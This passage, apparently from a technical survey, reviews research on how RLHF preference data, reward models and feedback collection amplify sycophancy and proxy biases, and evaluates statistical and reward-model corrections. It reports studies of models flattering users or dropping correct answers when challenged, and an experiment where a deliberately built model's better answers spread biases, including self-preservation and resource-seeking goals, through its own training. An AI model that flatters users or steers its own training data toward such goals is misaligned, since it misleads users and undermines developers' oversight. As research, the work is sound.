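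Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the best-known early evidence that raters' preferences contribute to sycophancy. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe how the paired answers differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model did. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

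No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A preference of 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which would multiply the odds of the policy giving the preferred answer by about 124 if β were 0.05. But an answer that agrees with a false belief gains the reward for agreement and loses the reward for truth, so the regression does not show whether training would make such answers more or less common.

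Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers per pair chose between a sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The preference model used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly, choosing the sycophantic answer 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model chose the sycophantic answer 95% of the time. The test was demanding because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

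Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues first used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the preference model picks one. As N increased, the chosen answer became less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poem and to praise a text because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed to it.

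### When training increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains why the same kind of reward can push in either direction. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. At the best policy for a given prompt, the share of answers that endorse the belief changes by

Cov(A, exp(reward / β)) / average of exp(reward / β),

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy increases across a set of prompts if and only if the average of this quantity is positive. For one prompt, this means that exp(reward / β) must be higher on average among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. The formula for a fixed gap is a special case.

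When the penalty is strong, the policy stays close to the starting model and only average rewards matter, so sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average. When the penalty is weak, a few exceptional answers can determine the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% are excellent and score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. If half of the starting model's answers agree, training with a penalty strength of β = 2 raises that share to 55%. With β = 0.5, the share falls to 15%, because the policy concentrates on the excellent corrections.

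The paper also relates this condition to the labels, using the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' preferences, a reward model with unlimited data will have an average reward gap equal to this number. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative average. If they win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of correcting answers. If the Bradley–Terry model does not fit, the raters' average preference guarantees a reward gap in the same direction only when it exceeds a margin that depends on the model's error.

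The experiments tested the later part of this argument. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting model.

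Corrections therefore had the higher average score on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for flattery. The instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, and the paper acknowledges that some of the gap could reflect a preference for encouraging language. None of these experiments varied the human labels, so only the mathematical argument supports the link from labels to the reward.

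One proposed explanation concerns how feedback is collected. People who label answers to their own prompts may favour answers that share their misconceptions, which independent raters would be less likely to hold. If so, reward models trained on data such as HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena votes should be more sycophantic than those trained on data in which different people write the prompts and judge the answers. The paper presents this as a conjecture, which could be tested fairly easily by having prompt writers and independent raters judge the same answers to the same prompts.

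### Sycophancy before preference training

Several studies have found that models are sycophantic before they see any comparisons, so policy training has existing sycophancy to amplify. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers released a version from every stage of training. The table gives their sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and after preference training, which comes next.

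| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates users or avoids challenging them | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. The average change over all nine is close to zero. Percentage points understate some of the changes, because a model that already agrees with 85% of opinions has little room to agree more. Tülu's increase from 84.8% to 92.0%, for example, doubles its odds of agreeing. But four scores fell, so this limit cannot explain the overall result.

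Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data activated a pattern inside each model that they had linked to sycophancy. In all three model families, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were fine-tuning datasets, and fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. They infer that fine-tuning exposes models to more sycophancy. However, in preference training a model learns from the difference between two answers, so the amount of sycophancy in the data matters less than whether the chosen answers have more of it than the rejected ones. On average, the chosen answers did have more in all three families. Only OLMo 3 had preference data that activated the pattern more strongly than its fine-tuning data, and it was also the only model whose sycophancy rose on all three tests.

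These results do not rule out human raters as a cause. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3, so that model's preference stage offers little evidence about people's choices. Yang and colleagues point out that models that had already gone through preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Raters' preferences could have reached the new models through that data, and nobody outside the companies that built the older models can check whether they did.

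In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with or without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards the suggested answer, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Across ten such comparisons between suggestions, the direction was the same before and after later training in 196 of 200 cases. Pretraining therefore seems to produce deference to a claim in the prompt.

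The tendency to give in to an objection developed differently during training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models that could take the test mostly kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. This behaviour was already present after fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues likewise found a decrease in Tülu 3 and an increase in OLMo 3.

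Labels may also favour agreement mainly where agreement is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the margins were often largest where the user deserved agreement. A reward model that cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones could learn from such data to reward agreement in general, which would turn a sensible preference among raters into a learned proxy.

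The evidence suggests that preference labels can increase sycophancy in some training pipelines but are probably not its main source. Counterfactual tests show that reward models often favour agreement with a wrong suggestion, and OpenAI believes that user feedback probably contributed to the GPT-4o episode. Neither finding shows how sycophantic the policy would have been with different labels. Training the same starting model on human comparisons with and without the preference for agreement would test this more directly.

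### Biases that come with better answers

A policy can also spread a feature that raters don't like and the reward model doesn't favour. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) uses its title term for cases where the model in training influences the preference data in a way that makes RLHF strengthen an unwanted behaviour. This can happen without the model being aware of its training, as long as its better answers tend to show the behaviour, because a comparison records which answer won but not why.

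They deliberately built such a model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to respond to prompts containing "can you" with two kinds of answer. Some answers were accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject, while others left it out but told the user to do something harmful. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and they paired the best and worst answers to each prompt for comparison. Only the chosen answer had the bias toward mentioning "AI" in 41.2% of the comparisons, and only the rejected one had it in 0.12%. When 20 crowdworkers judged answers to 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

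When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%, and DPO had the same effect. Best-of-N sampling with 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%.

Nine other biases became more common under best-of-N sampling. Three were propaganda (for sexism, populism and militarism), three promoted brands (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike), and three were goals that might help an AI system achieve other goals (preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning).

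The reward model's preference for the word explains only a small part of this. In pairs with similar content, mentioning "AI" raised the score by an average of 0.61. Among the answers that the biased model wrote, those with the bias scored 8.5 points higher, mostly because they were better answers. Hahm and colleagues also tested four outside reward models, which chose the version with "AI" in only 13–30% of similar pairs. Best-of-N sampling with these models still made the bias more common. Under the covariance condition, a feature spreads if the answers that contain it score higher, whether or not the feature itself raises the score.

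Two further experiments separated the causes. Best-of-N sampling with 16 answers raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33% when those answers were only slightly better, but did not raise it when they were no better. To test the effect of the reward model's own bias, Hahm and colleagues used it to train two ordinary models whose better answers did not tend to mention "AI". The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other, so a biased reward model can increase the bias by itself, but by much less than in the original experiment.

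Overlap, as described in the earlier sections, was very poor. The starting model's good answers usually contained "AI" and its bad ones did not, so the raters and the optimiser had little opportunity to separate "AI" from answer quality. The contrast between answers was also far greater than in ordinary data, where the alternative to a biased answer is seldom a harmful one. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the phenomenon arises without deliberate construction. A milder version seems plausible, for example if a model's most thorough answers also tend to be its most flattering.

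### Attempts to stop it

Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist irrelevant features. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer the model can use. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds artificial comparisons in which the losing answer comes from a different prompt, so that irrelevant features appear on both sides. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy to the starting one, counting each tie as half a win.

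| Reward model used in reinforcement learning | Highest share of answers with the bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The two methods that limited the bias also limited the improvement in quality. With best-of-N sampling, the bias grew along with quality under all three methods. A method that uses only data on which answers won cannot identify "AI" as the part to discard.

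They also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a model's answers to a prompt fell into two distinct clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. This flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and only 2 of 200 for an ordinary one. The trigger, "can you", was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, but more than half of them did not contain it.

### Looking where cases were found before

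Repeatedly collecting feedback is like sending cancer screening teams to the districts that reported the most cases the year before. Suppose two districts have equally many tumours, but one starts with 60% of the teams. It will report about 60% of the cases, and so receive 60% of the teams again the next year. If every team went to the district that reported more cases, the other would report none. More years of data would not reveal that the districts have equally many tumours, because the district that reported fewer cases would keep getting fewer teams.

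Policy training makes high-scoring answers more common, and the next comparisons come mainly from those answers. If half of the answers have a feature, two random answers to the same prompt differ in it 50% of the time. If 92% have it, they differ 15% of the time, and if 99% have it, only 2%. So as a feature becomes more common in the policy's answers, fewer comparisons can show what people think of it.

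The analogy is imperfect because training changes the answers themselves, whereas screening teams do not change the number of tumours. This change can expose a mistake. A rater might prefer a reply with one emoji to a reply with none. If the policy then puts several emojis in every sentence, new comparisons between a reply with ten emojis and a reply with two would show that people dislike the excess. The reward model could learn this only from the new data, because the first round contained no such replies.

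New comparisons can correct a proxy only if the answers still differ in the feature and raters notice the excess and dislike it enough to outweigh other differences. They are least likely to help when raters repeat a mistake from the original labels. For example, raters who overlook errors in confident answers will overlook them again in the second round. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.12 and a β of 0.2 raise a feature from 50% of answers to 65%. If every round starts from the previous policy and the labels reproduce the same gap, the share rises to 77%, 86% and then 92% over the next three rounds. Four rounds with a β of 0.2 therefore have the same effect as one round with a β of 0.05.

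Hahm and colleagues tested five rounds of collection. After each round, they had GPT-4.1 rank the answers that the best policy so far gave to 2,560 new prompts, and added the results to the existing comparisons. They then trained a new reward model and used it to train a new policy, starting again from the original biased model so that the bias did not carry over directly from one policy to the next.

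| Which answer mentions "AI" | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 41.2% | 28.5% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 16.9% |
| Both | 3.1% | 34.4% | 49.7% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| Neither | 55.6% | 37.0% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The bias spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, but quality also improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues attribute the change to the falling share of comparisons in which only the chosen answer had the bias.

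The new comparisons revealed little about the bias. The percentages imply that about 9,750 of the 10,240 new comparisons had "AI" in both answers, about 480 had it only in the chosen answer, and almost none had it only in the rejected one. The judge favored answers without the word when content was similar, but it almost never had a chance to reject an answer because of it. The new data probably helped by showing the reward model thousands of differences in quality that the word could not explain. They diluted the misleading comparisons but did not contradict them. That would have required good answers without "AI", and the policy had almost stopped writing answers without it.

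## Correcting for how the data were collected

The corrections a developer can use depend on how much they know about the collection process. A developer who runs the collection can set the chance that each judgement enters the data, while one who inherits a dataset has to estimate or assume that chance. A developer who can do neither can still try to remove a particular proxy, such as length, from the reward model.

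### Random assignment and records of who declined

If a developer assigns prompts to raters at random, medical experts are no more likely than other raters to judge answers full of jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions to overcome the limits of observational data. In their experiment with HH-RLHF, changing just a tenth of the prompts helped.

Random assignment does not correct for who became a rater. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) points out that even a randomised trial cannot fully remove selection bias if it takes place within a selected group. If a vendor recruits mostly young graduates, the results will still mostly reflect what young graduates prefer, even with random assignment.

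A developer that keeps a list of everyone it asked for feedback, including those who declined, can see part of what its data are missing. The survey in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had such a list, with each person's field, publications, citations, career length and earlier use of AI. The researchers could therefore compare people who replied with people who did not, and give more weight to answers from the kinds of scientists who seldom replied.

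Following up with a sample of users who gave no rating can show whether satisfaction affects who responds. In the thumbs example, 70% of users were satisfied with each style. Replies from 400 randomly chosen silent users per style would give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, small enough to show that the gap between the two styles' ratings is false.

Some people will ignore the follow-up too. If 60% of the satisfied users and 40% of the dissatisfied ones replied, 78% of the replies would be positive. But 46% of the sample would not have replied, so the developer would know only that the true share of satisfied users was between 42% (if all the non-respondents were dissatisfied) and 88% (if all were satisfied). Reminders or payments that raise the response rate would narrow this range. The developer could instead pay raters to judge a random sample of the unrated answers. This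 would leave few of the sampled answers unrated, but the raters might not know what the users had needed.

### Sampling with known probabilities

A developer who samples items at random for labeling can give the informative ones a higher chance of selection and correct for this later, as long as every item's chance is known and above zero. *Labels or Preferences?* works out how to set these chances on a fixed budget.

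In its setting, two AI models each guess a value for every item, such as how polite a request is. For each item, the developer can buy a person's own rating, buy only a judgement of which guess is closer, or buy nothing. The rating also reveals which guess was closer, but it costs more. If a judgement costs 1 unit and a rating costs ρ units, the chances have to satisfy

average of [ρ × P(rating) + P(judgement only)] ≤ budget / number of items.

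For example, with 10,000 items, a budget of 2,000 units and ratings that cost 5 units each, the developer could buy a rating for 3% of the items and a judgement for another 5%. The chance of buying each type of label can vary with the item's features and the two guesses. The method uses a small set of existing ratings to find the chances that would make the final estimate most precise, then uses them to decide at random which label, if any, to buy for each item. The labels are therefore missing at random by design.

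Some ratings are essential because judgements of which guess is closer cannot show how far both models are from the truth. If the guesses are 6 and 7, a person will call 6 closer whether the true value is 3 or 5. The paper proves that if the share of ratings is negligible, the estimate can stay wrong however many judgements the developer buys. Comparisons between chatbot answers have a similar limitation, since both answers may be false.

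The method estimates a single quantity, such as the relationship between cautious wording and politeness, and does not train a reward model. In the test on real requests, the researchers used existing human ratings to calculate which guess was closer, so the judgements contained none of the mistakes that raters would make. A developer who used the method with volunteers would know the chance of asking each person, but not the chance that the person would answer.

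### Inverse-probability weighting

Once a dataset exists, a developer can give more weight to the kinds of judgement that were less likely to enter it. Inverse-probability weighting gives each record a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being recorded. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) traces the method to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson.

In the earlier example, 73% of programmers and 27% of everyone else prefer the terser of two answers, and each group is half of the target population. Suppose each group could supply 10,000 judgements, but each judgement has a 4% chance of being recorded if it comes from a programmer and a 1% chance if it comes from anyone else.

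| | Programmers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded judgements | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Choices of the terse answer | 292 | 27 | 319 (64%) |
| Weight of each judgement | 25 | 100 | – |
| Weighted choices of the terse answer | 7,300 | 2,700 | 10,000 of 20,000 (50%) |

To train a reward model, the developer would multiply each comparison's loss by its weight. Weighting is useful when selection depends on recorded information that the reward model does not use, such as the rater's occupation. If selection depends only on the prompt and the answers, a sufficiently flexible reward model doesn't need the weights.

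Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few records count for a lot. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is 320 for these 500 judgements. If one group had only a 0.01% chance of being recorded, each of its judgements would have a weight of 10,000, and a single careless rater could noticeably change the result.

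The developer usually has to estimate the chances, and the estimate may leave out something important. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested weighting in a case where the right answer was known. It measured how often a language model's written reasoning faithfully reflected how it reached its answer. The rate was 50.7% across all problems, but about 7 percentage points higher across those the model solved correctly. Weighting the solved problems by their number of steps removed only 23% of this gap, or 34% with a more flexible calculation.

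### Doubly robust estimation

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a second model that predicts the missing judgements. For each possible judgement, let m be the predicted chance that the person prefers the terse answer, p the estimated chance of recording the judgement, and S equal 1 if it was recorded and 0 if not. With L equal to 1 if the person preferred the terse answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

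average of [m + (S / p) × (L − m)].

The last part of the formula uses the recorded judgements to correct errors in the predictions. As *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) explains, such an estimate converges on the true value if either the predictions or the chances of recording are right. The table shows the result for the programmers, for whom the true figure is 50%.

| | Right chances (4% and 1%) | Wrong chances (2.5% for both groups) |
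|---|---|---|
| Right predictions (73% and 27%) | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong predictions (60% for both groups) | 50% | 64% |

*Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random* (2026) develops a doubly robust method for cases where only a non-random sample contains the outcome. The method assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and it may correct nothing if its models of the sampling and the outcome are both wrong. It can also require information on judgements that nobody recorded, such as how many people of each occupation saw the answers.

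Neither method works if some kinds of judgement have no chance of being recorded. Weighting would require dividing by a probability of zero, and the doubly robust formula would depend entirely on predictions for those judgements, with no records to correct them. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* mentions restricting the analysis to cases with enough overlap, but the estimate then describes a narrower population.

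Both methods also fail when selection depends on the verdict. In the thumbs example, users rated 1.7% of warm answers and 1.3% of plain ones. Weighting by these rates would leave approval at 82% for warm answers and 54% for plain ones, since a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down for the same style would get the same weight. A second model would not help, because it would learn the same approval rates from the ratings.

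### Modelling why users did not copy an answer

To correct for selection that depends on satisfaction, a developer needs a model of how satisfaction turns into feedback. Wang and colleagues propose one, called ImplicitRM, for records of which answers users copied. They assume that

copy = satisfaction × action,

where each factor is 0 or 1. A user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also inclined to act. This divides users into four hidden groups. Satisfied users who act are the only ones who leave a copy. Satisfied users who don't act, dissatisfied users who would have acted, and dissatisfied users who would not have acted all look the same in the data.

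Suppose that a user has a chance y of being satisfied and a chance t of acting. If the user did not copy the answer, the chance that the user was satisfied is

y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

If y is 80% and t is 10%, as they might be for an answer about train times, this chance is 78%, so the missing copy provides almost no information. If y is 80% and t is 90%, as they might be for a piece of code, the chance falls to 29%. ImplicitRM trains one model to predict y and another to predict t. It repeatedly uses their predictions to estimate which group each uncopied answer belongs to, then updates both models to fit those estimates.

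Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which every answer already had a label for quality or safety. They treated the label as the user's satisfaction, simulated which answers users copied, and hid the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method's predictions explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
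| Counting every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best other method tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The two standard corrections did poorly partly because they still counted uncopied answers as disliked. ImplicitRM's advantage over simple counting was largest when few satisfied users acted. On UltraFeedback, its R² was higher by about 0.65 when 10% of them acted and by 0.10 when 90% did. Models trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also gave safer answers, according to an AI judge. On one set of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 92.6% of the time after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% after training with simple counting.

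ImplicitRM's training objective is provably unbiased, but only if the estimated probabilities of belonging to each group are correct. Data on copying alone cannot guarantee that they are. If 80% of users like an answer and 10% of those users copy it, the copy rate is 8%, the same as if 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. The equations also treat satisfaction and action symmetrically, so swapping the models that predict them would fit the data equally well. Which model ends up predicting satisfaction must therefore depend on something else, such as the network's starting point or the kinds of pattern it learns easily.

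The simulation also left out an important difficulty of real use, which is that people copy factual answers more readily than conversation. Wang and colleagues motivate the method with this fact, but their simulated chance of acting depended on the hidden label, not on the kind of text. Because of this, and because they adjusted the share of recorded positives by masking or unmasking at random, the copied answers were close to a random sample of the liked ones. The simulation also violates the proof's assumption that action is independent of satisfaction once the text is known, but this matters less because a dissatisfied user never leaves a copy in either case.

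### A Bayesian correction for thumbs ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan address the narrower problem of estimating the share of a chatbot's answers that satisfy users. For each topic, a developer knows how many answers users rated and how many of the ratings were positive. The developer doesn't know the share of satisfied users, or the response rates among satisfied and dissatisfied users. The counts give two equations for these three unknowns, so many explanations fit them equally well.

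The method adds rough prior beliefs about the response rates. It assumes that about 7% of satisfied users respond (plausible range 4–11%) and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond (plausible range 1.4–4.6). It assumes little about satisfaction itself. For topics with few ratings, the analysis also uses information from the other topics.

The test used 10,232 answers from UltraFeedback on 18 topics. GPT-4's scores stood in for users' opinions, and 62.5% of answers counted as satisfactory. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to 1, 3, 10 or 30 times as likely to respond as satisfied users, depending on the topic. The table gives the error in the estimated share of satisfactory answers, in percentage points.

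| Greatest excess response from dissatisfied users | No correction | Inverse-probability weighting by topic | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Weighting was almost exact when response rates differed only by topic, but failed when they also depended on satisfaction. The Bayesian method stayed within 4 to 13 points of the true value throughout, but when satisfaction had no effect on responses, its prior made the estimate worse than no correction. In 50 simulations at the 10-times setting, its 95% interval always contained the true value and was typically 40 points wide.

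The prior beliefs suited the simulation, in which the response rate among satisfied users ranged from 2% to 12% and averaged 7%. Real rates can be far lower. Google's programmers, for example, rated only 0.6% of answers. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore advise developers to set the priors from their own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Their shortcut assumes that about half of all users are satisfied, so the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up gives the ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to satisfied users' response rate.

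That shortcut would work badly for the commercial system that motivates their paper. The system's estimated satisfaction rate implies a ratio of about 9.5, but the shortcut would centre the prior on 1.9, more than two and a half standard deviations away on the scale the method uses.

The mistake would not show up as a poor fit. Without the informative priors, the model predicted the simulated ratings almost as well as the successful version did, but its estimate of the true satisfaction rate was off by 26 points. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking the result against a small set of interactions with known quality, which requires some of the labels the method was meant to avoid. The method's topics also group prompts, not styles of answer, so it would not remove a false advantage that warm answers have over other answers to the same kind of question.

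### Removing a known proxy

Other remedies target what the reward model has learned and don't require the developer to know how the bias arose. Earlier experiments changed the training pairs by adding ties, relabelling votes against refusals in LMArena, or adding jargon and vagueness to rejected answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* asks a language model which attributes are causally relevant to an answer's quality and uses its replies to guide training. The developer then depends on that language model's assessment of quality.

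Causal regularisation leaves the pairs unchanged and adds a penalty during training when the reward model's internal representation varies with a measured proxy, such as length. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) compare CRM, an existing method of this kind, with their own method, CARD, in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. CARD first learns to split a text's representation into a part related to the proxy and a part independent of it, then trains the reward model only on the independent part.

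They tested both on questions in which the user suggests an answer. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right" appeared mostly in correct answers, so a reward model could learn to favour the phrase itself. They then varied how often the phrase accompanied correct answers in the test data. In a second experiment, they made positive shoe reviews mention colour and negative ones mention size, then asked for the sentiment of each review. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the test sets.

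| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was clearly the most robust, though 60–63% is low. All the trained models were small, and the researchers had planted the biases and knew what to measure. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports gains on mathematics and dialogue from a related method, and also tests for length and sycophancy.

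Because CARD keeps only what is independent of the proxy, it also loses some information about anything valuable that correlates with the proxy. For example, if thorough answers tend to be longer, removing everything related to length would also remove some information about thoroughness.

Ng and colleagues also prove that a developer can recover the valuable features without measuring a proxy, by keeping only the features that every rater relies on. This works only if no irrelevant feature influences all the raters. If they all overlook errors in confident answers, confidence will look like a shared value. The proof also assumes that every rater cares about every valuable feature, so the method would treat a legitimate preference held by only some people as a bias. Their experiments tested only the version with a measured proxy.

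### When a length penalty makes answers worse

The simplest correction for length is to subtract points for every word. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else changes when a policy trains against such a penalty. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and set the reward to

original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

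where tokens are words or pieces of words. They trained four policies at each of three values of λ.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
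| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became overconfident. At λ = 8, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy on open-ended questions was 43 points, compared with 24 without the penalty. Its confidence also predicted less well which answers were right, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Neither problem would have shown up in a test that used only multiple-choice questions.

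Since the runs differed only in λ and random variation, the penalty very probably caused these changes. How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it discouraged hedging, which takes up words, and that training then exploited the reward model's bias toward confident answers. But stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from lost accuracy. The size of that loss is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The researchers tested this penalty with only one policy model and one reward model.

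They call this pattern "reward bias substitution" because suppressing one proxy shifts training pressure onto another. This shift doesn't necessarily affect every related feature. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This suggests that a length penalty could encourage sycophancy, but the training experiment found no significant change in how often the policy gave in to objections.

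### A published correction under best-of-N sampling

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published correction that fits a smooth curve relating reward to length and subtracts it from the scores. They applied it to five reward models. The correction seemed to work on prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, where the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

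That figure pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-N sampling chooses between answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers to essay questions are longer and score higher than answers to arithmetic questions, but length has no effect on scores within either group. The pooled correction would subtract points for length everywhere, so the reward model would give the shorter of two equally good essays a higher score.

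Something similar happened in the test. For answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, all four newer reward models ended with a negative correlation between length and reward, and in three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. On school mathematics problems, the correlation ended up positive for all five reward models and larger than before for the four newer ones.

After best-of-N sampling, the correction lowered the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate in two cases and raised it in two others. It also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by 3.6 points in one case. The correction failed to remove the link with length on three or four of the newer models, depending on the standard used, but it did not consistently make the answers they chose worse.

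### Why a fixed test set is not enough

The result of a correction depends on the policy that trains against it. Suppose that a reward model adds up scores for length, confidence and accuracy, and only accuracy is valuable. If these features have a normal distribution in the starting policy's answers, removing the reward for length changes the trained policy's averages by

confidence: −Cov(length, confidence) / β

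accuracy: −Cov(length, accuracy) / β,

where β is again the strength of the penalty for drift. If the longer answers are more cautious and more accurate, the trained policy becomes more confident and less accurate. If they are less accurate, the same correction improves accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no score from a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection. The proof holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer, because the test answers may not resemble those of the starting policy. Fixed tests can still be useful. In one set of experiments that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the results of optimising against it had a magnitude of 0.61–0.75.

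Developers can check a correction by using the reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, then measuring quality and several other features of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the check with two starting policies from different model families. Developers who have many answers from the starting policy can also weight them by exp(reward / β) to estimate what training would do. Like other forms of weighting, this becomes unreliable when the trained policy would favour answers that are rare in the sample.

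None of the 30 published studies of corrections surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, including two in the new tests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features, and the remaining thirteen did not measure whether the policy improved. Most of these corrections may still have worked, but the published evidence is not enough to establish that. Even a thorough check covers only the features that researchers chose to measure.

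### What each remedy can reach and what outsiders could check

| Remedy | Stages it can correct | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Prompt, answers and rater | Covers only people who take part and answers the model writes |
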